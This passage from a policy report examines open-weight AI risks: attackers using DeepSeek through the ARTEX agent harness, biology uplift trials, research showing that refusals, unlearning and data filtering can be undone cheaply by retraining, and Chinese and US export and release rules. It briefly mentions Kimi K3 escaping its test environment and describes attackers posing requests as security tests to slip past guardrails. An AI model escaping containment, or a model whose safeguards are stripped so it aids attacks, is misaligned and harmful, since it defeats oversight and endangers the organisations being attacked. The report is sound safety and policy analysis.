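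Closed models were harder for attackers to use, however. Charles Li, chief analyst at TeamT5, told NDTV that hackers very much want Western models but have to work much harder to get round their guardrails. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) describes an FBI alert of 13 November that analysed ARTEX systems run by attackers. The FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated because they were capable and fairly cheap, and showed no visible guardrails when an attacker presented the work as a security test.

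These reasons have at least as much to do with weak safeguards and low prices as with published weights. If Vapor Panda bought access to DeepSeek through an online service, a host with better filters might have stopped it. Help Net Security's account of CrowdStrike's findings does not establish whether the group used such a service or ran its own copy, and estimating what the open release added requires knowing which. Attackers can also get computing power from an online service without paying for it. In one campaign Amazon observed, they stole the access keys of legitimate AI customers and used the stolen service to look for more keys.

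The harness may have made more difference than the model. DeepSeek had been publishing capable models since well before 2026, but investigators first saw ARTEX used in attacks in August 2026. CrowdStrike then counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month was over. Newer DeepSeek models may explain part of the rise, and CrowdStrike may have become better at spotting the attacks, but the timing suggests that good free software for running models mattered a lot. That software is as hard to recall as model weights. ARTEX's developer took down the original code on 8 October after reports of abuse, but by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

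Earlier cases show that using AI doesn't guarantee a hacker success. In July, the security company Palo Alto Networks described a hacker in the Chinese city of Zhuhai who connected a DeepSeek model to an open-source agent. When an attack failed, the agent searched for known flaws and picked new targets by itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* lists three failed break-in attempts by the agent, but the hacker stole data from another system by hand. He did not fully compromise any of his intended targets. Some of those targets were in China, so Beijing has its own reason to worry about how people use DeepSeek.

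The gains look larger for experienced groups. TeamT5 reported in August that hackers linked to the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine work to AI. But the firm could not always tell which model the hackers used, and AI may not have caused all of the increase.

Google's threat researchers have seen no evidence of hacking without a human in charge, and one of them called the ARTEX attacks a warning shot from unskilled hackers. The security company Kaspersky, which investigated similar attacks on schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, found that the AI used techniques that defenders already knew how to detect. In those attacks, stealing passwords from several machines and exporting a database took less than an hour, so an organisation that checks its security alerts once a day would have missed it.

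So far, there is strong evidence that attackers favor DeepSeek and that AI lets them attack more targets at once, but weak evidence that they needed downloadable weights to do so.

### Help for novices in biology

Nobody has documented a comparable series of biological attacks, so researchers have to rely on experiments. Laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text, such as keeping cells alive and noticing contamination, so a model that does well on a written biology test might still be of little use to a beginner.

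Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the help of AI models or with only the internet. The participants attempted harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic code.

Four people in the AI group (about 5 percent) completed the core series of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (about 7 percent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it, but even that difference could have been due to chance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a plausible range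 from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced their chances, to 2.62.

The trial is good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in a few weeks. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect of AI. Modest improvements at each step may also matter more as models get better, for the same reason as in the five-step example.

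The trial also did not test any model from 2026, so someone using Kimi K3.1 Pro today would have a much newer assistant than the participants had. But because open-weight models lag the frontier, the old result is somewhat more useful for judging them. By the middle of 2026, the best open-weight models had probably matched the leading models of mid-2025, so the trial gives a rough idea of what a beginner might have achieved with an open model at that point. It can't show what an expert would achieve, or what a beginner would achieve with a model that someone had retrained for the purpose, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

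### What Chinese assessors have found

Chinese researchers have reached many of the same conclusions about Chinese models, for example in the Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 tests. Concordia AI also monitors the risks that leading models from China and abroad pose in cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. For each area, it scores what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then combines the two scores into an index.

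That index suits a closed model better than an open one. Strong refusals lower a model's risk score, but anyone with the weights can try to remove those refusals. Comparing the ability score alone with that of the best open model already available gives a better estimate of marginal risk. Still, monitoring many models in the same way makes it easier to see a gradual rise that a test of one release would miss.

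Tse and colleagues take more account of the difference. They conclude that an ability that would be safe behind a developer's filters may be too dangerous to publish, so developers should set lower danger limits for open-weight models. This conclusion isn't self-serving, because Z.ai, which helped write the framework, publishes its own models' weights and would be subject to the stricter limits. The framework explains how to assess a model but does not report how dangerous any particular model is.

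They also leave out the possibility that a model escapes human control, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this more likely. That is a reasonable reading, but Kimi K3's escape from its test environment is a reason to keep checking. Thousands of people can run an open model in places far less secure than a government laboratory.

DeepSeek itself acknowledged in its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, which Tse and colleagues cite, that better reasoning can make a jailbroken model's harmful answers more practical to carry out, and that users can weaken the model's protections by training it further.

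By late 2026 several Chinese developers were also acting as though their models had become more dangerous. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a level where "it's actually possible to do harm". The Chinese government had already proposed banning exports of AI that could attack critical infrastructure, so the companies may have been responding to regulators as much as to their own tests.

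### What evidence would settle the question

For biology, researchers could repeat the 2025 trial with current models and more people. One group would use the internet, a second a closed model with its filters on, and a third an open-weight model with its refusals removed. The difference between the second and third groups would show what open weights add for a novice. A fourth group could use last year's best open model, to show how much more the newest release adds. The researchers would need harmless tasks and tight security, since the altered model could be dangerous.

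Better records of cyberattacks would help more than new experiments. When CrowdStrike or Google investigates an intrusion, it could report which model the attackers used and whether they ran their own copy or bought access from a host. It would help even more to know whether they had altered the model, and whether they had tried closed models first and given up. If most attackers were ordinary customers of hosted services, better filters at those services would reduce the harm without limiting publication. The case for stricter limits before release would be much stronger if most attackers ran altered copies on their own machines.

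Investigators could also compare attacks before and after a major release. In the months after the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, they could check whether attackers switched to it and whether those who did broke into more organisations than those who kept using older models. If attackers switched but didn't break into more organisations, that would suggest the release had added little danger. Investigators would have to account for new harnesses and for changes in what security companies can detect, or they might attribute the effects of a tool like ARTEX to Moonshot's model.

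No single company has all of these records. CrowdStrike sees its customers' networks, hosts see who rents their models, and Chinese authorities hear about attacks on Chinese organisations that American investigators may never learn of.

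## Whether safeguards survive release

Researchers have undone nearly every safeguard they have tested inside an open-weight model, usually for little money. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data holds up best, but experiments from 2026 suggest that an attacker with the right data can reverse even this cheaply. If safeguards lasted after release, the American and Chinese governments would have much less to argue about, because American officials would worry less about who downloaded Kimi K3 and Chinese officials would worry less about gpt-oss.

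### Why refusals are shallow

A model picks up most of its knowledge in the first stage of training. Developers later teach it to refuse requests, using far fewer examples, which changes what the model tends to say but leaves most of its knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues, who call such a change a "wrapper" around abilities that are still there. A model that learned virology from thousands of papers still has that knowledge after it learns to decline questions about viruses, and a little more training can get it to answer them again.

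A company that retrains a model on its own customer records may accidentally weaken the model's refusals. Tse and colleagues cite research in which common, harmless datasets had this effect. O'Brien and colleagues retrained protected models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to dangerous biology, and the safeguards they had added after the main training quickly stopped working. A hospital that adapts an open model should therefore retest the safeguards, even if it trusted the original.

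Deliberately removing safeguards often takes few resources as well. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering, some harmless in intent and some malicious. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0, for no help, to 1, for specific and convincing help. For every model, at least one kind of tampering produced a score above 0.74.

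The experiment included only altered models that had lost at most a tenth of their score on a general knowledge test. This rule excluded models that agreed to everything but were too damaged to help anyone. Even so, the scores mostly measure willingness to answer. A small model may agree to explain how to make a pathogen and get it wrong, so the experiment is strong evidence that refusals can be removed but much weaker evidence of how dangerous the altered models are.

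### Defences added after the main training

Some developers try to train models whose safeguards survive later changes. One method simulates an attacker during training and adjusts the weights until the model still refuses after the simulated attack. Another, called circuit breaking, disrupts the internal activity that leads to harmful answers.

Hossain and colleagues tested five versions of Meta's Llama 3 with defences like these, and all five failed. They used weights published by the defences' designers, so the failures can't be due to mistakes in rebuilding the defences. Training after the first stage also seemed to affect tamper resistance in opposite directions in Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, so a defence that works on an American model may need separate testing on a Chinese one.

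Designers commonly claim that their defences survive thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, each a small adjustment to the weights, according to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues. Other researchers needed only several hundred steps to break the best defences. Designers probably test against the attacks they had in mind when they built the defence, but real attackers can use others.

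Unlearning is a more ambitious approach that tries to remove the knowledge itself from a finished model. The most common baseline is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which trains the model to respond to dangerous text with nearly random internal activity while processing other text as before. Research cited by Tse and colleagues found that unlearning tends to hide knowledge rather than remove it. In some cases, retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples restored it.

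### Filtering the training data

A developer can avoid the problem of hidden knowledge by keeping that knowledge out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues, including Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the case for joint oversight, tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They drew up a list of terms from about 24,000 documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every training document that contained at least two of the terms, or 8 to 9 percent of the total. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a second program, which put harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

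The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests and much worse on questions about dangerous biology. The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by retraining the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this retraining, more than ten times as many as the later defences withstood on their own. Retraining on Wikipedia did not change how well the models answered questions about dangerous biology.

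Filtering a subject out of the training data lasts longer than training a model to refuse, because it leaves an attacker more to do. A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge in its weights, and almost any further training may help an attacker recover it. With a filtered model, the attacker has to find good material on the missing subject and train the model on it.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and passages from the training data instead of whole documents, so a history article could lose a paragraph on disease and keep the rest. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about one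 thirtieth. After the same refusal training, the model filtered by passage declined health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) added a second safeguard to data filtering. After filtering out medical documents, Glarou and Jaggi interrupted ordinary training every 50 steps to train the model to do worse on some of the documents they had removed. The protection grew with the size of the model. Undoing it took about three times as much retraining as undoing filtering alone at 113 million parameters, and about 20 times as much at a billion.

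*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on models that learn patterns in proteins instead of human language. The researchers, several of whom work at UK AISI, removed viral proteins from the training data. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect was larger in bigger models, but retraining on the missing virus families reversed it at every size.

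| Experiment | Largest model (parameters) | Material removed | Effort to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Text related to biological threats | Resisted up to 305 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medical words and passages | 13 times as many tokens as RMU |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medical documents, with active suppression | 2.09 million tokens, against 0.10 million for filtering alone |
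| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | About $47 to $79 of computing |

The token counts are not directly comparable, because Glarou and Jaggi treated a model as recovered once it could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it could answer questions about dangerous biology. The advantage of filtering over unlearning also varies between studies. In Rathi and Radford's largest model, removing whole documents gave only about one and a half times the protection of RMU, a much smaller gap than O'Brien's team found between filtering and later defences.

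#### What reversal costs

All of these defences are cheap to remove. Undoing the combined defence in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model takes 2.09 million tokens, or 0.010 percent of the amount used to train it originally. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing. They treat the 10,000 steps of retraining as enough to restore the lost knowledge, whereas *Deep Ignorance* presents them as how long its models resisted. The disagreement hardly matters to an attacker, because ten times as much retraining would still cost under $1,000.

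O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 training steps could easily run thousands more, but they expect the training data to be harder to get. The research dataset they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble because few people have the expertise. The protein experiment shows the limits of this argument, since its missing sequences came from a standard scientific database. Filtering is therefore most useful where the dangerous knowledge is scarce and takes experts to assemble, and much less useful where an attacker can download what the developer left out.

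The results may not apply to the models that worry governments most. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the largest model in these experiments. The effect of model size also differed between experiments. As a share of the original training, larger models needed less retraining to undo the safeguards in Rathi and Radford's experiment and more in the protein experiment.

### Where filtering fails

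A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, each with a short scientific summary that contained the answer. The filtered models answered well when given the summaries. An agent that can search the web could find such summaries itself. A person could search too, as the researchers point out, so the model may add little when the information is easy to find. It may add more when the information is scattered over many papers that a novice would struggle to understand.

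Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them worse at using the summaries, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

Filters also remove harmless material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes one that caught 98 percent of the unwanted material, but only 44 percent of what it removed was unwanted. A drug company choosing between two open models might prefer the one whose developer had removed less biology from the training data. If only American or only Chinese developers filtered strictly, some of their customers would have a reason to choose the other country's models.

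Filtering training data also works better against some kinds of harm than others. In the experiments that O'Brien and colleagues reviewed, removing toxic text did not reliably make models safer, and sometimes made them easier to trick. They suspect that filtering keeps models from learning precise facts that come from a small part of the training data, but does not prevent general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request.

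By that reasoning, hacking is a poor candidate for filtering. A developer can remove descriptions of past attacks from the training data, but a model finds flaws mainly by understanding what a program does, which it learns from ordinary code. A model that is good at repairing software has learned much of what it needs to break into it. Tencent and Moonshot had to deal with this overlap when they reduced their models' hacking abilities before release. The filtering experiments in the table all concern biology or medicine, so they provide little evidence about hacking, the best-documented form of misuse.

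A newer approach would put risky abilities in a separate part of the model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained with added modules that specialise in subjects such as virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Removing a module removes its ability and leaves a model close to one that never saw the data on that subject. A developer could publish the general model and keep the cybersecurity module for vetted defenders. In the experiment, one training run produced five versions of a model with different abilities, at a fifth of the cost of training each version separately on filtered data.

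Modular training may also cope better with imperfect labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* reports that related methods still worked when developers had identified only half of the harmful examples. But Tse and colleagues note that researchers have shown modular training only at small scale. Developers would also have to isolate the dangerous part of hacking in one module without including ordinary programming skill.

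### What anyone can do after publication

Once the weights are public, developers and websites can still make misuse a little harder. Developers can mark a model so that they can recognise copies of it and models derived from it. The mark can be a watermark, which is a hidden pattern in the weights, or a fingerprint, which is a distinctive response trained into the model. Researchers can also compare two sets of weights to infer whether one came from the other. Tse and colleagues say that people can defeat watermarks and tracing with some effort, so these methods will mostly catch careless people.

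Tracing can show that a criminal's model came from Qwen, which would help fill in the missing records of attacks, but it can't show who altered the model or where other copies are running. Watermarks in a model's output are also limited, because someone with the weights can switch the marking off or remove it with further training.

Websites that distribute models have more power over which models the public can get. They can take down modified versions whose refusals have been removed, and ask for identification before someone downloads a risky model. These measures would work best against people who can't alter a model themselves and rely on someone else's version. However, Tse and colleagues cite research showing that even the original developer's limits on use often disappear when someone modifies a model and uploads it again.

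The two countries also use different model-hosting sites. China blocks Hugging Face, and many Chinese developers use Alibaba's ModelScope. If Hugging Face removed a dangerous derivative, the same file could stay on ModelScope, and vice versa. The companies running the sites could notify each other of removals without any agreement on wider AI policy. Private copies and copies on smaller sites would remain, but the worst derivatives would be harder for a beginner to find.

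Companies that host the largest models can also check users' identities and watch for abuse. A developer can study misuse of its own hosted version and warn others about what people running the model privately may be trying.

An update to an open-weight model takes effect only where users choose to adopt it. If Alibaba found a flaw in a Qwen model and released a fixed version, everyone who had built a derivative would have to switch to that version and repeat their own training. A bank might do this, but an attacker would keep using the old version.

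### What durable safeguards would offer both countries

A lasting safeguard would stay with the model file wherever people copied it. A hospital in Ohio would have some protection against misuse of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot without having to trust the company to monitor its customers, and a hospital in Chengdu would have the same protection against misuse of an American model. Neither government would need to know who had downloaded which models. Companies could keep publishing models, and researchers and poorer countries could keep adapting them for all but the most dangerous uses.

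Filtering training data also makes cooperation easier to justify domestically. A good filter would let Chinese companies keep publishing their best models, which a limit on releases would not. American and Chinese researchers can share filtering methods without teaching each other much about building stronger models, but they would have to be more careful with the text that the filters remove. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld the documents they had filtered out, and the two countries could do the same.

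The benefit would arrive slowly because models already published will keep whatever knowledge they have, and an attacker can keep using them until a safer new model becomes much more useful. One developer that skips the safeguards can also undo the benefit for everyone, so both countries would need most of their leading publishers to take part.

### What would count as success

A safeguard succeeds if the model adds no risk beyond that of existing open models, even after a skilled attacker has done their best to remove the safeguard. It doesn't have to be unbreakable, because an attacker who could restore the missing ability would still have no reason to start with the new model. This standard gets easier to meet as older open models become more dangerous, so developers would also need a fixed baseline to detect a gradual rise in risk.

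To show that a safeguard meets this standard, a developer would need to let outsiders attack it by any method, with search tools and relevant documents. The model would have to be about as large as those companies release. Testers would measure whether the model helped people carry out realistic but harmless tasks, as in the 2025 biology trial. They would also check that it was still good at ordinary biology and programming, because developers won't adopt a safeguard that ruins their product.

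Reports of safeguard tests should include the money, data and expertise needed for the easiest successful attack. A safeguard can make an attack 20 times harder and still leave it needing only a tiny fraction of the resources used in the original training. The easiest attack matters more than the average one because a single team that succeeds can publish its modified model for everyone else.

None of the defences described here has met this standard. Filtering comes closest in biology, where it has removed knowledge without obviously harming other abilities and where good replacement data may be hard to get. The next result would be convincing if outside experts with a realistic budget and web access could not make a much larger filtered model more useful to a novice than last year's open models.

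## What governments and developers require before release

No safeguard inside a published model has yet stopped a skilled attacker, so governments and developers have the most control over a model before anyone can download it. China has drafted the most detailed rules for this stage. The US federal government mostly relies on companies to volunteer for testing, while the European Union imposes duties that depend largely on how much computing power was used to train a model. Several Chinese developers became more cautious in 2026, partly in response to China's draft rules.

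A rule that reduces danger can resemble one that protects a national lead, because both may prevent model weights from leaving the country. But a safety rule should be strictest with dangerous models and with forms of release that leave the developer no control over misuse, while a rule meant to protect a lead should be strictest with the most valuable technology, whether or not it could be used for harm.

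### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. The proposal would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026).

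The commerce ministry has revised the catalogue regularly since 2001. Recent additions are mostly methods for processing rare earths and making magnets and batteries, industries that China dominates, which gives it leverage over other countries, as the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) explains. The AI entries are more varied. The table draws on the summary in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the international law firm Akin. The last column is an interpretation, since the ministries did not give a separate purpose for each entry.

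| Technology | Proposed rule | Purpose it would mainly serve |
|---|---|---|
| AI that writes malicious code and evades detection, if it meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Ban | Safety |
| AI that helps find software flaws, above set benchmarks | Licence | Safety and advantage |
| Models trained on what China classes as "core data" | Ban | State secrecy |
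| Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive class | Licence | State secrecy |
| Weights, source code and architecture of leading models | Licence | Advantage |
| Certain AI chip designs, and software for running more than 10,000 AI chips together | Licence | Advantage |
| High-performance translation of Chinese and ethnic minority languages | Licence | State security |

The commerce ministry emphasised safety. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, its spokesperson said terrorists or other hostile groups could use some of the technologies to attack sensitive systems, which would threaten "the shared security of humanity". Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also mention preventing the outflow of core technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter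 grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the controls as a way to limit transfers of tools that Beijing considers vital to its competition with Washington.

Chinese leaders separate these aims less sharply than the table does. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi said that protecting intellectual property relates to national security. On that view, a ban on exporting hacking tools and a licence requirement for exporting chip designs both protect the country.

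### Which models the draft would cover

The ministries would require a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests. Core technology includes the weights, important checkpoints (versions saved partway through training), source code, architecture, and methods for training the model or running it faster.

#### Training computing

The draft covers models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. No released Chinese model had reached that level by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk, which cites Epoch AI's estimates. The most any had used was about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold.

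Most large Chinese models use a mixture-of-experts design, which limits the computing needed for a model of a given size by activating only some of its parameters for each token. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per token for each active parameter. The name of one of Alibaba's largest models, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, indicates 2.4 trillion parameters in total and 95 billion active at a time. By that rule, it would have to train on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, compared with about 7 trillion if all its parameters were active for every token. A test based only on training compute would therefore miss some very capable Chinese models.

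#### Number of parameters

The second test covers many of these models because it counts all parameters, active or not, against a threshold of 2 trillion. ChinaTalk found only four Chinese models since mid-2024 that exceeded it: Kimi K3, Baidu's Ernie 5.0 and two versions of Qwen3.8. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai had models near or above 1 trillion parameters, and their next ones could easily exceed 2 trillion.

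A developer could avoid the licence requirement, however, by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters and spending more computing on training, and the result might be better than a carelessly trained model of 2.1 trillion. The number of parameters is also a poor measure of danger. A large model trained on poetry would need a licence, but a small one trained to break into banks might not.

#### World ranking

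A model also qualifies if it ranks among the world's top ten at the time of export. The ministries would look at rankings from "mainstream" Chinese and foreign testing organisations and large industrial platforms. The rankings could be based on overall performance, specialised ability, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency, but the draft does not name the rankings that count.

This is the vaguest of the three tests and the strongest sign that the ministries want to protect an advantage. A model could need a licence because it ranked among the world's ten safest, which would make no sense if the rule were designed only to keep dangerous models in the country. The test could also cover a fairly weak model that many people use because it is cheap. Because rankings change often, a company might need a licence one month and not the next.

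#### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The tests give different results for Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which has fewer than 2 trillion.

| Question | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Did training take at least 10^26 operations? | No, by Epoch AI's estimates | No, by Epoch AI's estimates |
| Does it have at least 2 trillion parameters? | Yes | No |
| Is it in the world's top ten? | Makes no difference, since its size is enough | Depends on the ranking officials choose |
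| Would its developer need a licence if the weights were still private? | Yes | Only if it met the ranking test or another entry in the catalogue |
| Would the draft control the published weights? | No, because they are already public | No, because they are already public |

Moonshot and Z.ai had published both models by the end of August. The draft exempts AI technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, so the tests matter mostly for future models. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the final rules are issued.

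A much smaller model could still need a licence because of its training data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe an exception for models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1 percent of the training material. If officials measured that share in tokens, a model trained on 20 trillion tokens could include up to 20 billion tokens of important data. The developer would also have to show that the data had not substantially improved the model's research ability in the field concerned, take safety precautions, and prevent the model from reproducing the data. These conditions protect Chinese data well but barely address the risk of someone using the model to attack, for example, a hospital.

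### Whether posting weights is an export

Announcement No. 48 does not settle how Chinese law will treat model weights posted on a website. A company that sells a model to a customer in Brazil has clearly exported it, but a company that posts weights online has no particular foreign customer, and users in Beijing and São Paulo can download the same file.

The question already matters because part of the announcement took effect at once. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any technology on the draft list, and finish registering exports already under way. This requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It applies when a company transfers ownership of technology abroad, authorises people abroad to use technology held in China, or passes control of that technology to a foreign owner. The ministry can add other cases.

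None of the listed cases mentions posting weights, but an open licence does authorise people abroad to use a model. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example of what companies must register. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases. Exporters must decide for themselves whether they have to register, so a cautious company would probably do so.

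The ministry's explanation also suggests that publication counts as an export. Xinhua reports that the spokesperson listed open-source release among the kinds of technology export that would qualify for automatic licensing, which would in effect let a company go ahead as soon as it filed.

Companies have evidently acted on that reading. On 22 October, a social media account run by the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续*. The duty had taken effect six days earlier. The companies may have registered mainly because of their overseas licensing, but the report makes it likely that officials also expect developers to register large open-weight releases. If so, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, would also have had to be registered, since People's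 Daily Online describes it as the world's largest open model.

Akin still considered the scope of the registration duty unsettled on 20 November. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the South China Morning Post that it was unclear what automatic licensing would mean in practice (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). He warned that the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and global cloud companies.

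### What the treatment of each route suggests

The ministry would treat the same model differently depending on how it reached users abroad.

| Route | Proposed treatment of a restricted model | Developer's control over misuse |
|---|---|---|
| API, app or website | Outside the controls | High |
| Reduced version on a customer's device | Outside the controls | Low |
| Company's own cloud servers abroad | Export, but may qualify for automatic licensing | High |
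| Weights given to a foreign customer | Export that needs a licence | Low, though the developer knows the customer |
| Publishing the weights | Automatic licensing | None over private copies |
| Weights already public | Outside the controls | None over private copies |

A safety regulator would probably be strictest about publishing the weights, but under the draft rules, a company might find it easier to publish a model than to give it privately to a bank in Singapore. The exemption for public technology also does not depend on how dangerous the technology is. If a developer posted a prohibited hacking tool before the rules took effect, anyone could later export it.

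Publishing weights also gives rivals a lot of information, so protecting Chinese technology cannot fully explain the lenient treatment either. The ministry appears to be balancing that aim against the influence and goodwill that Chinese companies gain abroad from open models. It also promised to ease exports of technology needed for joint projects by members of WAICO, China's new international AI organisation. This promise serves diplomacy more than safety, since a dangerous model is no safer in a member country.

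The ban on malicious-code technology comes closer to a safety rule. Automatic licensing applies only to restricted technology, so a company could not use it to publish something on the prohibited list. The effect on general models depends on how officials apply the thresholds. A model skilled at ordinary programming can often write malicious code too, so a strict reading could stop companies from publishing their best coding models.

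ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that required registration while the changes were still a draft, and it thinks the government wants better information about exports before it decides what to license. Registration also helps officials notice when a Chinese AI company is about to come under foreign ownership. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, an agent start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. Chinese authorities later had the deal reversed, and under the new controls they could stop a similar sale on export grounds.

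#### Draft status after the consultation

The public could comment until 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have adopted the final catalogue by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), which the law firm posted on 3 December, still describes the additions as proposed, but this is weak evidence because the article reads as if the firm wrote it before the consultation closed.

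Companies must register exports on the draft list until it is adopted, but the proposed bans and licence requirements are not in force. The promised exemptions are not in force either, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to treat them as law yet.

### China's other requirements

China's rules for AI services at home apply alongside the export controls. Regulations from 2023 require companies to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The regulations cover services in mainland China but not research that a company keeps from the public. A developer therefore has to satisfy regulators before launching a chatbot there, but posting the same model's weights for researchers abroad may not count as such a service.

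TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, addresses open models more directly in its nonbinding AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached a third edition in September 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, state which uses of a model they prohibit, and tell people who download it about its risks and their own security responsibilities.

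TC260's advice may help honest users, but a criminal will ignore the list of prohibited uses. The approach would do more for safety if hosting sites enforced the shared rules.

China may introduce stricter rules. In early November its top economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers, Ding and Anderson report. One of the agency's officials said China intended to build security measures into the development process. That would suit open-weight models better than rules for online services, because safeguards added only at deployment are missing from copies that people run themselves.

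### The United States

Under its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government encourages companies to publish open-weight models but largely lets developers decide whether and how to release them. The plan argues that open models have geostrategic value because they could become global standards in business and research. To support open models, it recommends giving start-ups and academics better access to computing power and helping small businesses adopt the models.

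The plan asks CAISI to assess the national security risks of advanced models and to study whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions. The risk assessments could lead an American company to delay a dangerous release. The study of Chinese models mainly helps American companies compete, although it also benefits customers who want accurate answers.

The executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary testing of high-risk models before release. A developer that declines to take part can still publish its model's weights, so the order relies on developers' cooperation even for open-weight models, where mistakes are hardest to correct.

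American officials can be much firmer with closed models. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5, according to Shivam. The same directive would have come too late to restrict access to a model whose weights were already public.

#### An American rule that China's draft resembles

China's figure of 10^26 operations appeared earlier in US policy. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order that required developers to report on their largest models. In January 2025 his administration used it again in the AI Diffusion rule, which would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025.

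The Diffusion rule applied only to unpublished weights. American export law generally doesn't restrict published information, so a developer could have avoided the rule by publishing its model. The Chinese draft has almost the same gap, except that the developer would first have to file for an automatic licence. In both systems, export officials have more control over a private sale to one foreign company than over a release to the whole world. This suits laws meant to keep technology from rivals, but it is poorly suited to a danger that comes from criminals anywhere.

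California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, also uses the figure of 10^26. It requires developers of models above that level to publish a transparency report when they release one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law counts making a model available for others to copy or modify as a release, so it covers open weights. It is mainly a safety measure, because it applies to both open and closed models and does not favour American companies. It requires disclosure but does not let officials block a release.

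#### Removing DeepSeek from government systems

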